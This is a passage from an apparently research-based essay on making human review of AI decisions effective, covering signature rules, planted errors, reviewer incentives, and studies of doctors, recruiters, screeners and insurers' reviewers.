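If people check less when they share responsibility, an organization might do better to put one person's name on the decision. Company audits offer a large real-world test of this. A team of accountants does the work under a senior accountant called the engagement partner, but the audit report traditionally carried only the firm's name. Britain began requiring partners to sign in their own names for financial years ending in April 2009 or later.

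Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, found improvements in the first year. Companies' abnormal accruals fell. These are parts of reported profit that depend on accounting judgments and look unusual for that kind of company, so researchers treat them as a possible sign of manipulation. Fewer companies met an earnings threshold, and auditors stated reservations about the accounts in more of their reports. Audit fees also rose. In an excerpt in Cooley's *PCAOB May Soon Require that Engagement Partners be Named in Audit Report*, Carcello and Li argue that a more accountable partner may have the team do more work, which would fit the higher fees.

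The United States introduced a weaker rule in January 2017. American partners still sign the firm's name, but the firm must identify them in a separate form on the website of the audit regulator, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) reports higher audit quality, higher fees and shorter delays in the rule's first year.

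In *What's in a Name?*, Cunningham, Li and colleagues (2019) initially found something similar when they compared the same companies before and after the rule. Abnormal accruals and the estimated risk of misstated accounts fell, but auditors also seemed to give more incorrect opinions on companies' internal controls.

But audit quality can change from one year to the next for many reasons, just as inappropriate antibiotic prescribing fell by 11 points in practices that received no intervention. Cunningham and colleagues therefore subtracted the change in a comparison group:

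$$\text{effect} = (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{newly named}} - (\text{after} - \text{before})_{\text{comparison}}$$

If a measure falls by 2 points both among companies whose partners are newly named and among companies that the rule doesn't affect, the estimated effect of the rule is zero. In a simple before-and-after comparison, the whole fall would have looked like an effect of the rule. The method assumes that both groups would have changed by the same amount without the rule.

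One comparison group was companies that had already named their audit partners in material from shareholder meetings, and another was companies whose audit reports came out shortly before the rule took effect. In comparisons with these groups, eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no significant effect. Companies did recognize bad news in their accounts sooner, but one significant result among nine measures may be chance.

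The American rule may have had a small benefit, but the data are precise enough to suggest that it was smaller than Britain's. In the comparison with companies that had already named their partners, the 95 percent confidence interval for abnormal accruals runs from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014, while Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 in Britain.

The difference may arise because partners feel more answerable when they sign a report than when they are named on a separate form, which the firm can file up to 35 days after the report enters the public record. However, Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found no substantial change in audit quality when the Netherlands required signatures. American partners may also have had less room to improve, since they already faced inspections and a greater threat of lawsuits.

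The British result could also be partly wrong. Britain introduced the rule during the financial crisis. Carcello and Li compared British companies with American and other European ones, but the crisis may have affected these groups differently.

Neither rule changed how many people did the audit or who led it, so these studies test the effect of naming a person, not whether one reviewer is better than several. An insurer whose doctors already sign their denials, and know the medical director can identify them, shouldn't expect much from displaying their names more prominently.

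### Making the second review count

If the insurer asks two doctors to "review the denial", each can reasonably assume that the other has read the file. It could instead ask one to read the patient's records and the other to call the doctor who requested the treatment. Each would then contribute something the other can't, and either doctor could catch an error that shows up in both the records and the call. The drawback is that if the first doctor misses an error that appears only in the records, the second can't catch it.

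The doctors should also record their judgments before seeing each other's. Cymek's two experiments showed no clear advantage in hiding the first inspector's marks, but separate judgments let the insurer see when its doctors disagree. If both doctors start from the software's draft, they may still make the same mistake, so at least one should judge the case without seeing the draft.

The insurer also needs to identify each doctor who missed an error, perhaps by planting errors. If it records only that "the review" failed, it is evaluating the doctors as a team, and people checked less when they were evaluated that way.

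Finally, the insurer has to decide what happens when the doctors disagree. The table uses the earlier example, in which the software gets 50 of 1,000 decisions wrong and a reviewer catches 30 of those errors but changes 20 right decisions to wrong ones. It assumes that all the reviewers are this good and make their mistakes independently.

| Rule | Errors missed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
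|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Two reviewers, either can override | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Two reviewers, both must agree to override | 32 | less than 1 | 32 |
| Two reviewers, a third settles disagreements | 18 | 1 | 19 |

Letting either doctor override the AI catches the most errors but also overturns the most correct answers. This makes sense if a missed error is much more harmful than a needless override. Cymek's pairs showed the same trade-off, finding more targets but also raising more false alarms than people working alone.

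Requiring both doctors to agree before overriding the software has the opposite effect. It prevents needless changes, but in the example it lets through 12 more of the software's errors than a single reviewer would. Catalonia's prison service similarly requires a second person to approve any change to the algorithm's rating.

Sending disagreements to a third doctor leaves the fewest wrong decisions, and she would review only about 63 of the 1,000 cases. She should decide without knowing which of her colleagues agreed with the software, or she may side with it. She can't correct errors that both colleagues missed, because those cases never reach her.

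## Audits and planted errors

When two doctors share a review, each can be careless if nobody will find out who missed an error. A doctor who works alone can be careless too, because hardly anyone traces her mistakes to her. An insurer can trace more of her mistakes by auditing finished decisions, or by planting known errors in her queue and recording which ones she catches.

### When checking pays

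A purely selfish reviewer will check a case only if the penalty she expects to avoid is worth more than the effort, so that

$$p \times d \times q \times L > c$$

where $p$ is the AI's error rate, $d$ is the chance that checking finds an error, $q$ is the chance that someone traces a missed error to her, $L$ is what a traced error costs her, and $c$ is the cost of checking.

Suppose the insurer's software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the doctor finds 60 percent of its errors when she checks, and someone traces 5 percent of missed errors to her. If each traced error costs her $500 in lost pay or standing, checking saves her an average of $0.30 per case (0.02 × 0.6 × 0.05 × $500). If checking takes $2.50 worth of her time, she won't do it.

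Now the insurer plants errors in a further 2 percent of cases and records every miss. This adds $6 to what she gains from checking (0.02 × 0.6 × 1 × $500), which is more than enough. Planting errors in 0.75 percent of cases would be just enough. Planted errors have a large effect because the insurer knows about all of them, while patients report very few of the real ones.

The insurer could also make checking cheaper. Gérard Cachon, a professor at the Wharton School, argues in *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* (Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative) that anything that makes inspection faster or easier will improve outcomes. If the software cut the cost of checking to $0.25 by showing the doctor which page of the records to read, even the original $0.30 would be enough. But if no amount of effort would reveal the error, $d$ is zero, and neither penalties nor planted errors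 will help.

The model treats checking as all or nothing and assumes the doctor never overrides a correct decision, an assumption that matters a great deal once penalties are involved. It also leaves out professional pride. If catching a real error is worth $200 to the doctor because she cares about the patient, checking gains her another $2.40 per case, for a total of $2.70, and she will check without any planted errors. Many doctors probably care that much, so the model describes the reviewers an insurer should worry about rather than the typical one.

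### Why better AI weakens the incentive

Pride becomes a weaker motive as the AI improves, because the doctor has fewer errors to catch. If the software's error rate falls from 2 to 0.2 percent, the conscientious doctor's gain from checking falls from $2.70 to $0.27. The table shows the selfish doctor's gain per case. She will check only if it exceeds $2.50.

| AI's error rate | 5% of missed errors traced | Every missed error traced | 5% traced, plus planted errors in 2% of cases |
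|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $1.50 | $30.00 | about $7.50 |
| 2% | $0.30 | $6.00 | about $6.30 |
| 0.2% | $0.03 | $0.60 | about $6.00 |

With the best AI, even a perfect audit of every decision would not make checking worth the selfish doctor's time. Only planted errors give her an incentive to check that hardly depends on how good the AI is.

The pay needed to keep people vigilant rises sharply as the AI becomes more reliable, a problem Cachon and his colleague Hamsa Bastani call the human-AI contracting paradox (Knowledge at Wharton, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*). Yin, Su and Li (2026) prove a more general version in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*. If pay rises in proportion to the number of correct answers, the expected payment needed to sustain a given level of effort grows at least as fast as $1/p$, where $p$ is the AI's error rate. More elaborate pay rules based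 only on accuracy may slow this growth, but the payment still rises without limit as $p$ approaches zero. Random spot checks don't solve the problem, because a reviewer who copies a nearly perfect AI will pass nearly all of them.

One proposal is to make the AI give a wrong answer on a small random share of tasks and pay the reviewer a bonus for each one she corrects. Her incentive to check then depends on how often errors are planted rather than on the AI's own error rate. The proof that this works assumes she chooses her effort before she knows which tasks are tests, so the scheme works only if she can't recognize them.

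Effort can fall even when nobody is threatening or paying the reviewer. Athey, Bryan and Gans (2020), in *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence*, model a person who cares which option the organization chooses and can work to find out which is best. If the person has the final say, effort $e$ satisfies

$$(1-\beta E)\,b = g'(e)$$

and if the AI has the final say, it satisfies

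$$(1-E)\,b = g'(e)$$

Here $E$ is the chance that the AI identifies the employer's best option, $b$ is what the person gains from her favourite option, $\beta$ is the fraction of that gain she gets from the employer's best option, and $g'(e)$ is the marginal disutility of her effort $e$. If $b$ is 1, $\beta$ is 0.8 and $g'(e)$ equals $e$, raising $E$ from 0.5 to 0.9 reduces her effort from 0.6 to 0.28 when she decides, and from 0.5 to 0.1 when the AI decides.

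Giving a person the final say therefore preserves some effort, but a better AI reduces that effort whether or not she has the final say. Athey and colleagues show that an employer may even prefer an AI that is less reliable than the best available, or one biased towards options the person dislikes, to keep her working. Once the AI is good enough, the employer does better by letting it decide.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua tested a similar idea on 181 professional recruiters. Each recruiter reviewed 44 job applications and judged which candidates had enough mathematical ability for an interview, with a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's numeracy, so each judgment had a right answer. Some recruiters worked alone. Others had an AI that was right 100, 85 or 75 percent of the time, and knew roughly how accurate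 it was.

The less accurate AI made recruiters work harder. Recruiters whose AI was 85 percent accurate followed about 74 percent of its recommendations and spent roughly 20 seconds on each application, about as long as recruiters without AI. Those whose AI was 75 percent accurate followed only about 53 percent of its recommendations and spent around 10 seconds longer on each application.

It is much less certain whether it also led to better decisions. Recruiters made the right choice about 72 percent of the time without AI, 74 percent with the better AI and 75 percent with the worse one. The difference between the two AI groups could easily be chance ($p$ about 0.5). On a 10-point score that also took account of recruiters' confidence, those with the worse AI did better, but the difference was only marginally significant ($p$ between 0.05 and 0.06).

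Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, makes the more damaging objection that the better AI would have been right 85 percent of the time on its own. By this measure, the recruiters relied on it too little. Collins also doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, partly because the instructions for the two AIs differed in wording as well as in the numbers given. The experiment is good evidence that people put in less effort alongside a better AI, but an employer should find out whether its reviewers improve on the AI before paying them to be vigilant.

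Checking less can also be the right response to a better AI. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) models a reviewer who takes the full consequences of missed errors into account. Suppose an error takes five minutes on average to find and ten to repair, while a missed one takes 600 minutes to clean up later. The reviewer should then spend about 12 minutes checking each draft if 10 percent of drafts contain an error, about 4 minutes if 2 percent do, and no time if fewer than about 0.85 percent do. At both 10 and 2 percent, about 0.85 percent of drafts will still go out with an error, so an AI that improves from one rate to the other saves time but doesn't make the finished work more accurate.

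The danger is in stopping checks too early. In Lijo's example, an employer needs 352 audited drafts without a single error to be 95 percent confident that checking is no longer worthwhile. Lijo also ran an experiment in which an AI model reviewed another AI's drafts. When told that errors were ten times rarer than they were, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief and let a wrong figure through in 22.5 percent of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate. Human reviewers may behave differently, but they also often have to guess the error rate.

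### Auditing finished decisions

The best evidence that audits can change behaviour comes from Indonesian villages building roads with public money. Olken (*Monitoring Corruption*, 2007) randomly varied the chance of a government audit across more than 600 road projects. Independent engineers estimated what each road should have cost, and Olken treated the difference between the official cost and this estimate as missing money. Raising the audit rate from 4 to 100 percent reduced missing money by 8 percentage points. Olken also found the audits cost-effective.

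The starting rate of 4 percent is close to the doctor's 5 percent chance of being traced, so the experiment shows what can happen when that chance becomes a near certainty. However, people pad accounts deliberately, while a doctor who misses an error doesn't know she missed it. But she knows whether she opened the file, and a likely audit should affect that choice.

Auditing is expensive for the insurer. If its software is wrong in 2 percent of cases, the insurer must trace about 42 percent of missed errors to make checking worthwhile for reviewers. If its auditors find only 60 percent of the errors in the cases they examine, they would have to re-review roughly seven in ten decisions to reach that rate. Planting errors is far cheaper because the insurer already knows the answers. It still needs to audit a small random sample, because it can't learn from planted errors how often the software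 is wrong or what its real errors look like.

### Why people miss rare errors

Reviewers can miss rare errors even when they are trying to find them. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect, and it affects people who search X-rays for tumours or bags for weapons. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping, Caplin and colleagues, 2026) analysed an experiment in which students sorted images of white blood cells into cancerous and healthy. When 10 percent of the images showed cancerous cells, students missed 51.1 percent of the cancerous images on average, although the experimenters had told them the proportion. Taking a majority vote of seven students increased the miss rate, because a majority tends to be wrong when most individuals are.

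Epping and colleagues then ran a field experiment with 290 people on DiagnosUs, a platform where users compete for small prizes by labelling medical images. One in five of the unlabelled images showed a cancerous cell. These images were mixed with images that had known answers, which were used to give users immediate feedback and determine the prizes. When 20 percent of the known images were cancerous, users missed about 35 to 40 percent of the cancerous cells in the unlabelled images and raised false alarms on about 10 to 15 percent of the healthy ones. When 50 percent were cancerous, users missed fewer cancerous cells but raised more false alarms.

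Known cases can therefore change how readily people report a problem in the other cases. In signal detection terms, this seems to be mostly a change in the criterion, not an improvement in telling the two kinds of cell apart. But the known images made up a third of the total, and their mix changed a lot. An insurer that plants errors in 2 percent of cases only raises the share of wrong drafts from 2 to about 4 percent, so it shouldn't expect much help from familiarity alone.

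### Planted weapons at the airport

Airport security has used planted errors for decades. A system called threat image projection inserts a pre-recorded image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray of a passenger's bag. When the screener presses a button to report a threat, the system immediately shows whether it planted the image. If it did, the image disappears and the screener has to examine the bag again.

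*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues) covers four years of records from a European airport, with 1,199,838 planted images and 728 screeners. The system aimed to plant an image in 2.9 percent of bags. The screeners knew about the monitoring, and the European Union requires extra training for anyone whose catch rate falls below a threshold.

The researchers first asked how many planted images it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones. They measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. A reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication, required an average of 125 images per screener in half a year. Reaching 0.8, the minimum Buser and colleagues recommend before a score has consequences for a screener, required 214 images, and reaching 0.9 required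 481.

They also compared these scores with nearly 1,200 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners caught 79 percent of these items. A screener whose catch rate on planted images was one standard deviation higher had roughly 1.5 times the odds of passing a covert test. The catch rate on planted images is therefore a fair guide to how well a screener catches real threats, although screeners caught more of the planted images.

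Every screener worked with the system, so the study doesn't show that planting images makes screeners more careful. Their catch rate rose over the four years, but part of the rise may have come from familiarity with the images, since the airport replaced as little as 10 percent of its library of about 1,000 each year. As more screeners neared a perfect score, their performance became harder to tell apart, and the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. Buser and colleagues advise replacing the easiest images once the average catch rate approaches 90 percent.

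### Planted errors in the output of AI

Recent experiments on AI review have mostly used planted errors to measure reviewers rather than to motivate them. Anthropic's dangerous commands and the wrong marks shown to Greek teachers are both examples. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's ratings of teaching videos after researchers had deliberately made some of the ratings wrong. The experts detected 29 percent of the errors when the rating was off by two points, 41 percent at three points and 55 percent at four.

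The experts agreed less with the AI's ratings when they were wrong. But they revised their own ratings in 21 percent of cases when the AI was wrong and 17 percent when it was right, so their doubts had little effect on what they changed. An insurer that tests its doctors should therefore score the decisions they sign as well as any concerns they flag.

It should also choose planted errors that resemble the software's real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave them to several AI review systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from the paper. These reviewers were machines, but people can easily overlook missing information too. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) cites rates of 1.47 percent for hallucinations and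 3.45 percent for omissions in clinical summaries written by language models. If the planted errors were all false statements, they would test doctors only on the less common problem.

### A testing scheme for the insurer

Suppose each of the insurer's doctors reviews 200 cases a month and the insurer plants errors in 2 percent of them, or four a month. To estimate a catch rate $h$ to within a margin $m$, with 95 percent confidence, it needs about

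$$n = \frac{1.96^2\,h(1-h)}{m^2}$$

planted errors. For a doctor who catches 60 percent, this gives the following numbers:

| What the insurer wants to know | Planted errors needed | Time at four a month |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate within 20 points | 23 | 6 months |
| Catch rate within 10 points | 92 | 23 months |
| Catch rate within 5 points | 369 | almost 8 years |

The airport gets enough data because a screener sees an average of 345 planted images in six months. Planted images appear for 2.9 percent of bags, so that means about 12,000 bags. A doctor who reads medical records will never work that fast. But ten doctors together see 40 planted errors a month, so the insurer can estimate the team's catch rate to within 10 percentage points in a little over two months. That estimate is good enough to test a new procedure or find out whether catch rates fall when queues are long.

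The insurer can spot a rubber-stamper much sooner. A doctor who approves everything is certain to miss five errors in a row, while one who catches 60 percent of errors has about a 1 percent chance of doing so. Among 100 doctors this careful, though, about one would miss her first five by bad luck, so the insurer should talk to the doctor or run more tests before it considers a penalty.

Each doctor should learn her result as soon as she signs, because fast feedback may help her as much as the incentive does. Managers responsible for the length of the queue should see only the team's rate. Someone with no stake in quick approvals should see the individual results and also audit a sample of each doctor's real cases.

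Fair penalties require more data than the insurer has, and planted errors without consequences give a selfish doctor no reason to check. The insurer would do better to pay her a bonus for each planted error she catches, as Yin and colleagues propose. With planted errors in 2 percent of cases, a bonus of about $185 would make checking worthwhile for the doctor in the original example and would cost the insurer about $2.20 per case on average. A doctor who had an unlucky month would lose some extra pay but keep her job.

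No planted denial may reach a patient. The safest method is to use copies of closed cases with established answers, changing the names and dates so that the doctor doesn't recognize them. The program that sends letters should have no address for these cases. If the insurer plants an error in a live case instead, the system must stop the decision at sign-off, restore the original draft and return the case for a real review. Each day, before any letters go out, staff should check that the number of errors removed matches the number planted.

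### Recognizable plants, needless overrides and lost trust

Doctors will try to recognize planted errors, and some will succeed. Buser and colleagues cite a study in which screeners thought about a third of planted images looked unrealistic. A doctor who can spot a planted case without opening the records can collect the reward and go on approving everything else. In the $500 example, checking still pays as long as she can recognize no more than about 63 percent of planted cases this way. Even then, the measured catch rate will overstate how often doctors catch real errors.

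The insurer can make planted cases harder to recognize by basing them on errors that patients have successfully appealed, using each case only once, and having the software that drafts the real decisions draft these too. It can then compare how often doctors catch planted errors with how often they catch real ones found by audit. If doctors catch 90 percent of the planted errors and 50 percent of the real ones, the planted errors are too easy to catch or too obviously planted.

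More seriously, penalizing only missed errors encourages doctors to override everything, just as an auditor who never objects to overrides would. In the $500 example, overriding every draft unread saves the doctor about $10.50 per case in expected penalties, while checking saves her $6.30 and costs $2.50. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* warns more generally that overcorrection could become a systematic bias against AI outputs.

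An expected penalty of about $7 for each needless override would make checking more attractive than blind overriding. The insurer could do this by re-reviewing one override in ten and charging $70 for each that proves unjustified. These reviews would also provide the false-alarm rate, which the airport study lacked because the system did not separate false alarms from bags that broke other rules, such as those on liquids.

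Testing may also damage trust, especially if doctors discover it by accident. But an insurer gains little from keeping the scheme secret, since a test that a doctor doesn't expect can't make her more careful. The insurer can announce how often it plants errors, what happens to the results and how it protects patients, while hiding only which cases are planted.

Even an open scheme could weaken other safeguards. Olken also encouraged villagers to monitor the road projects themselves, which had little effect overall. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista (2020) reanalysed the experiment and found that the villagers' monitoring substantially reduced missing spending in villages without a government audit, but not in villages with one. Doctors might similarly stop raising doubts about the software if they assume that the testing team will find its faults. The insurer should keep asking doctors to report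 real errors and pay at least as much for those reports as for reports of planted ones.

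## Reviewers who cannot find or correct the error

Planted errors and bonuses can give the insurance doctor a reason to look for mistakes, but they don't help if she can't recognize them or has no power to change the decision. The last claim in the argument for sign-off, that checking finds the errors, depends on what the reviewer can do.

### What a reviewer needs before she can answer for a check

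It is unfair to blame a reviewer for missing an error she could not have found, or for leaving one she could not have corrected. She can fairly be held accountable for a check only if she has the skill to recognize an error, information that would reveal it, time to look and authority to change the decision. *The contractual vacuum*, a 2026 paper on how public bodies buy AI, gives a similar list and warns that oversight without information "risks becoming a ritual rather than a safeguard". In *The Safety Failures We Are Not Instrumenting*, Kasneci and Kasneci (2026) likewise argue that review may be nominal if reviewers lack time, evidence or authority.

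There is a practical argument as well as a moral one. If the four conditions are independent, the largest share of errors that a fully motivated reviewer can correct is

$$\text{share corrected} = i \times t \times s \times a$$

where $i$ is the share of errors that her information would reveal, $t$ is the share of cases she has time to check, $s$ is the chance that she recognizes a visible error when she checks, and $a$ is the chance that her override takes effect. If these are 80, 50, 75 and 80 percent, she can correct 24 percent of the errors. A harsher penalty for missing errors can't take her past that limit.

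But a reviewer who can't make the check may still be answerable for signing anyway. If the insurance doctor knew she had no time to open the records, she could have told someone or declined to sign. Whether it is fair to blame her for staying silent depends on what would have happened if she had spoken up.

### Forty heart sounds

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI stops working. They asked 48 physicians, 18 of whom were final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the help of an AI. They told participants the AI was 96 percent accurate, but edited its recommendations so that it got worse after every ten recordings. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording,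 as a further sign that something was wrong.

| Recordings | AI right | Doctors right after seeing the AI's answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 90% | 81.5% |
| 11–20 | 60% | more often than the AI, less often than doctors alone |
| 21–30 | 50% | more often than the AI, less often than doctors alone |
| 31–40 | 0% | 58.3% |

The AI's last ten recommendations were all wrong, and the doctors followed about 42 percent of them. Afterwards, only six of the 48 doctors said without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said so.

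Half the doctors had to classify each sound recording before they saw the AI's answer. This did not improve their final accuracy overall. On the last ten recordings, they were right 52.1 percent of the time, compared with 64.6 percent for the doctors who saw the AI's answer first.

The accuracy of the doctors' first, unaided answers did not fall significantly over the 40 heart sound recordings. But the doctors lost confidence in their own judgment before their trust in the AI declined. Although they could reach many right answers on their own, they lacked the skill to know when to stand by them.

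Their deference was more reasonable than it looks. Suppose a doctor is right 80 percent of the time alone and believes that the AI is right 96 percent of the time. If the doctor and the AI make mistakes independently, she should expect them to disagree in about 22 percent of cases and the AI to be right in 86 percent of those, so she should usually defer to it. If the AI's accuracy has really fallen to 60 percent, they will disagree in 44 percent of cases and she will be right in 73 percent of those, but she can't easily detect the change. Over ten recordings, she would expect about four disagreements instead of two, and an AI that was still right 96 percent of the time would produce four or more about one time in six.

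A hospital could distinguish an accurate AI from an inaccurate one much sooner. If it collected 240 independent judgments from 24 such doctors, it would expect about 54 disagreements with a 96 percent accurate AI and about 106 with a 60 percent accurate one. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that hospitals and developers should share accountability because they can monitor a system across many patients.

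The trial has limits as evidence about accountability. Nobody told the doctors that they would have to defend their answers, so we can't tell from the trial whether that would have helped. They had only a recording and a few facts about each patient, and the mismatched pictures may have caused some of the mistakes in the last block. The AI's accuracy also collapsed much faster than it probably would in a hospital.

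More experience reduces the problem but does not solve it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions had all been right, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the rest.

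### Reviewers who bring their own bias

The heart sounds had right answers, and the doctors wanted to find them. But a reviewer who is supposed to prevent discrimination may not want the same result as the people who wrote the policy.

Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues studied this in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose which person in each pair to hire or lend to. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed sums and decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose people who had solved more sums or repaid more.

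About a third of the professionals had no AI. Another third saw recommendations from a "fair" AI that ignored gender and nationality, and the rest saw recommendations from a "generic" AI that favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told the professionals which kind they had, and warned those with the generic AI that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the fair AI and the generic AI equally often. Without AI, they favoured women and Germans. The fair AI removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias, while the generic AI led them to discriminate against women and Italians. Their own preferences affected their choices as much with an AI as without one. As overseers, they therefore let through some of the generic AI's bias and added some of their own to the fair AI's recommendations.

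Lack of skill probably doesn't fully explain this, because participants were paid for picking productive applicants and were not held accountable for fairness. In follow-up interviews with 13 participants, the professionals saw their role as representing their employer and didn't want to challenge its guidelines. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override the AI, and complained that they never learned whether decisions had turned out well. If a bank wants its reviewers to catch discrimination, it has to tell them what counts as discrimination and hold them accountable for that as well as for profit.

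Most participants would also have earned significantly more by following either AI every time. But the researchers had trained both AIs on the same pool of applicants, so the advice was probably better than it would have been for new applicants.

### A human with no extra information

In *Putting a human in the loop*, Sele and Chugunova (2024) gave reviewers no information that the algorithm lacked. The 292 participants, mostly students in Zurich, used nine facts about each of several American teenagers to predict how the teenagers had ranked in a mathematics test. They could choose advice from a statistical model or from another person, and the experimenters had made the advice from both sources almost identical. Some participants had to submit the advice unchanged, and others could adjust it.

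Being able to adjust the advice made people choose the algorithm more often (73 percent of the time instead of 66). But their adjustments slightly increased the average error of the predictions, from 17.4 to 18.0 percentile points. Participants also changed the predictions with the largest errors less often than the others (60 percent versus 64 percent), and by smaller amounts.

The harm was small, and the participants were students without training or feedback, but the experiment illustrates the information condition well. The model had already used everything in the profile, so its largest errors were probably about teenagers who did much better or worse than their profiles suggested, and nothing on the screen would have shown participants which teenagers those were. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for an accurate prediction, but a larger bonus would not have given them any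 more information about the teenager.

The insurance doctor is better placed to find an error if she can call the patient's own doctor or find a test result that the software never received. If she has only the information the software had, her employer should first find out whether she uses it better than the software does.

### Time and authority at naviHealth

American insurers offer many older people private plans, called Medicare Advantage, in place of the government's Medicare programme. UnitedHealth, the largest of these insurers, owns naviHealth, a company that manages patients' care after they leave hospital. naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre by comparing her with millions of earlier patients.

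Ross and Herman (2023), reporters for the health news site STAT, reported the case of Frances Walter, an 85-year-old with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm predicted she could leave her nursing home after 16.6 days. According to her medical notes, she couldn't dress, use the toilet or push a walker without help. A naviHealth medical director cited the prediction when concluding she no longer qualified for care, and her insurer, a naviHealth client, stopped paying on the 17th day. More than a year later, a federal judge called the decision "at best, speculative".

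Some of the company's employees could see such problems. STAT (2023) obtained internal messages showing that employees raised alarms in 2021 because their superiors were rejecting efforts to bypass the algorithm and pay for longer stays. Several of the patients involved still needed daily infusions to treat infections. Later in 2023, Ross and Herman reported that naviHealth had set a target of keeping stays within 1 percent of the predicted length, which is about four hours for a 17-day stay. Former employees said that missing the target could lead to discipline or dismissal.

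These employees were held strictly accountable for agreeing with the algorithm. NaviHealth denied that the tool decided coverage and described it as a guide for planning care. Nursing homes also used to profit by keeping patients too long, so some of the shorter stays may have been appropriate. But an employee who risks her job by acting on good evidence that a patient needs another week has little real authority to override the algorithm.

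The time available for review also fell. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, found that in 2021 a UnitedHealthcare committee approved software to help decide whether to authorize care in advance. A doctor or nurse still had to verify the evidence, but in tests the software had cut the average review by six to ten minutes. At a hypothetical 30 cases a day, that would free three to five hours per reviewer, which the company could use for closer reading or for more cases.

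UnitedHealthcare's denial rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9 percent in 2020 to 22.7 percent in 2022. The increase coincided with several automation projects, but this doesn't prove they caused it. When one model increased denials in testing, a company committee credited the model in its minutes with finding evidence that reviewers had missed. But the subcommittee warned that nurses and doctors may face pressure to rubber-stamp what an algorithm recommends.

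A heavy caseload limits how many errors even a conscientious reviewer can catch. If a proper check takes 12 minutes, she can do 40 in an eight-hour day. With 160 cases in her queue and a 60 percent chance of catching an error when she checks, she will catch 15 percent of the errors unless she can tell beforehand which cases need attention. Holding her accountable for all 160 might make her work longer, but checking them all properly would take 32 hours.

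### When overriding makes decisions worse

The danger discussed so far is that reviewers let errors through. If the AI is more accurate than the reviewer, stronger pressure to intervene may also make her reject more correct answers.

Let $p$ be the AI's error rate, $H$ the share of its errors that she overrides, and $F$ the share of its right answers that she overrides. Her overrides reduce the number of wrong decisions only if

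$$pH > (1-p)F$$

The checking reviewer from the first section caught 60 percent of errors and overrode about 2.1 percent of right answers. Her overrides improved the results when the AI was wrong in 5 percent of cases, but they would worsen the results if its error rate fell below about 3.4 percent. The table shows what would happen in 1,000 cases if the error rate were 2 percent. In the last row, her manager has pressed her to find more errors, and she overrides on weaker evidence without getting better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

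| | AI errors fixed | Right answers spoiled | Wrong decisions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Reviewer as before | 12 | 21 | 29 |
| Reviewer under pressure to intervene | 15 | 52 | 57 |

Her usual overrides would be justified only if a missed error were about 1.7 times as harmful as a needless override, and those she makes under pressure only if it were about 3.5 times as harmful. She could also avoid the problem by demanding stronger evidence as the AI improves, but she would need to know how good the AI is, and her manager would have to accept fewer overrides.

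The heart-sound trial shows the same problem. On the first ten recordings, the AI was right 90 percent of the time, but the doctors were right only 81.5 percent of the time after seeing its answers. To score that low, they must have rejected more than 9 percent of its right answers, even if they caught none of its errors.

Judges may be doing something similar with risk scores. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) cites evidence from several parts of the United States that judges frequently override recommendations to release defendants, and that they often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green counts these overrides as harmful. The unequal treatment is hard to defend, but the overall effect of jailing more people is harder to judge, for the same reason as in Kentucky.

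The evidence is mixed. Green also mentions an evaluation of a child-welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. Without testing its reviewers, an employer can't assume that they resemble either those staff or the Zurich students.

### Whether to trust reviewers or the institution

Green examined 41 laws, policies and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms and found two flaws. First, most research suggests that people can't do what these policies expect of them. Second, the policies make it easier to adopt bad systems, because an agency can answer criticism by pointing to the human who makes the final decision. If the system then does harm, that person becomes a "moral crumple zone", taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

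Green's example is a wrongful arrest in Detroit, where police relied on a false match from facial recognition software. The police chief blamed the investigators, saying "it wasn't facial recognition that failed". The detective had done poor work, but the department had chosen to use a system that the chief himself said was wrong 96 percent of the time.

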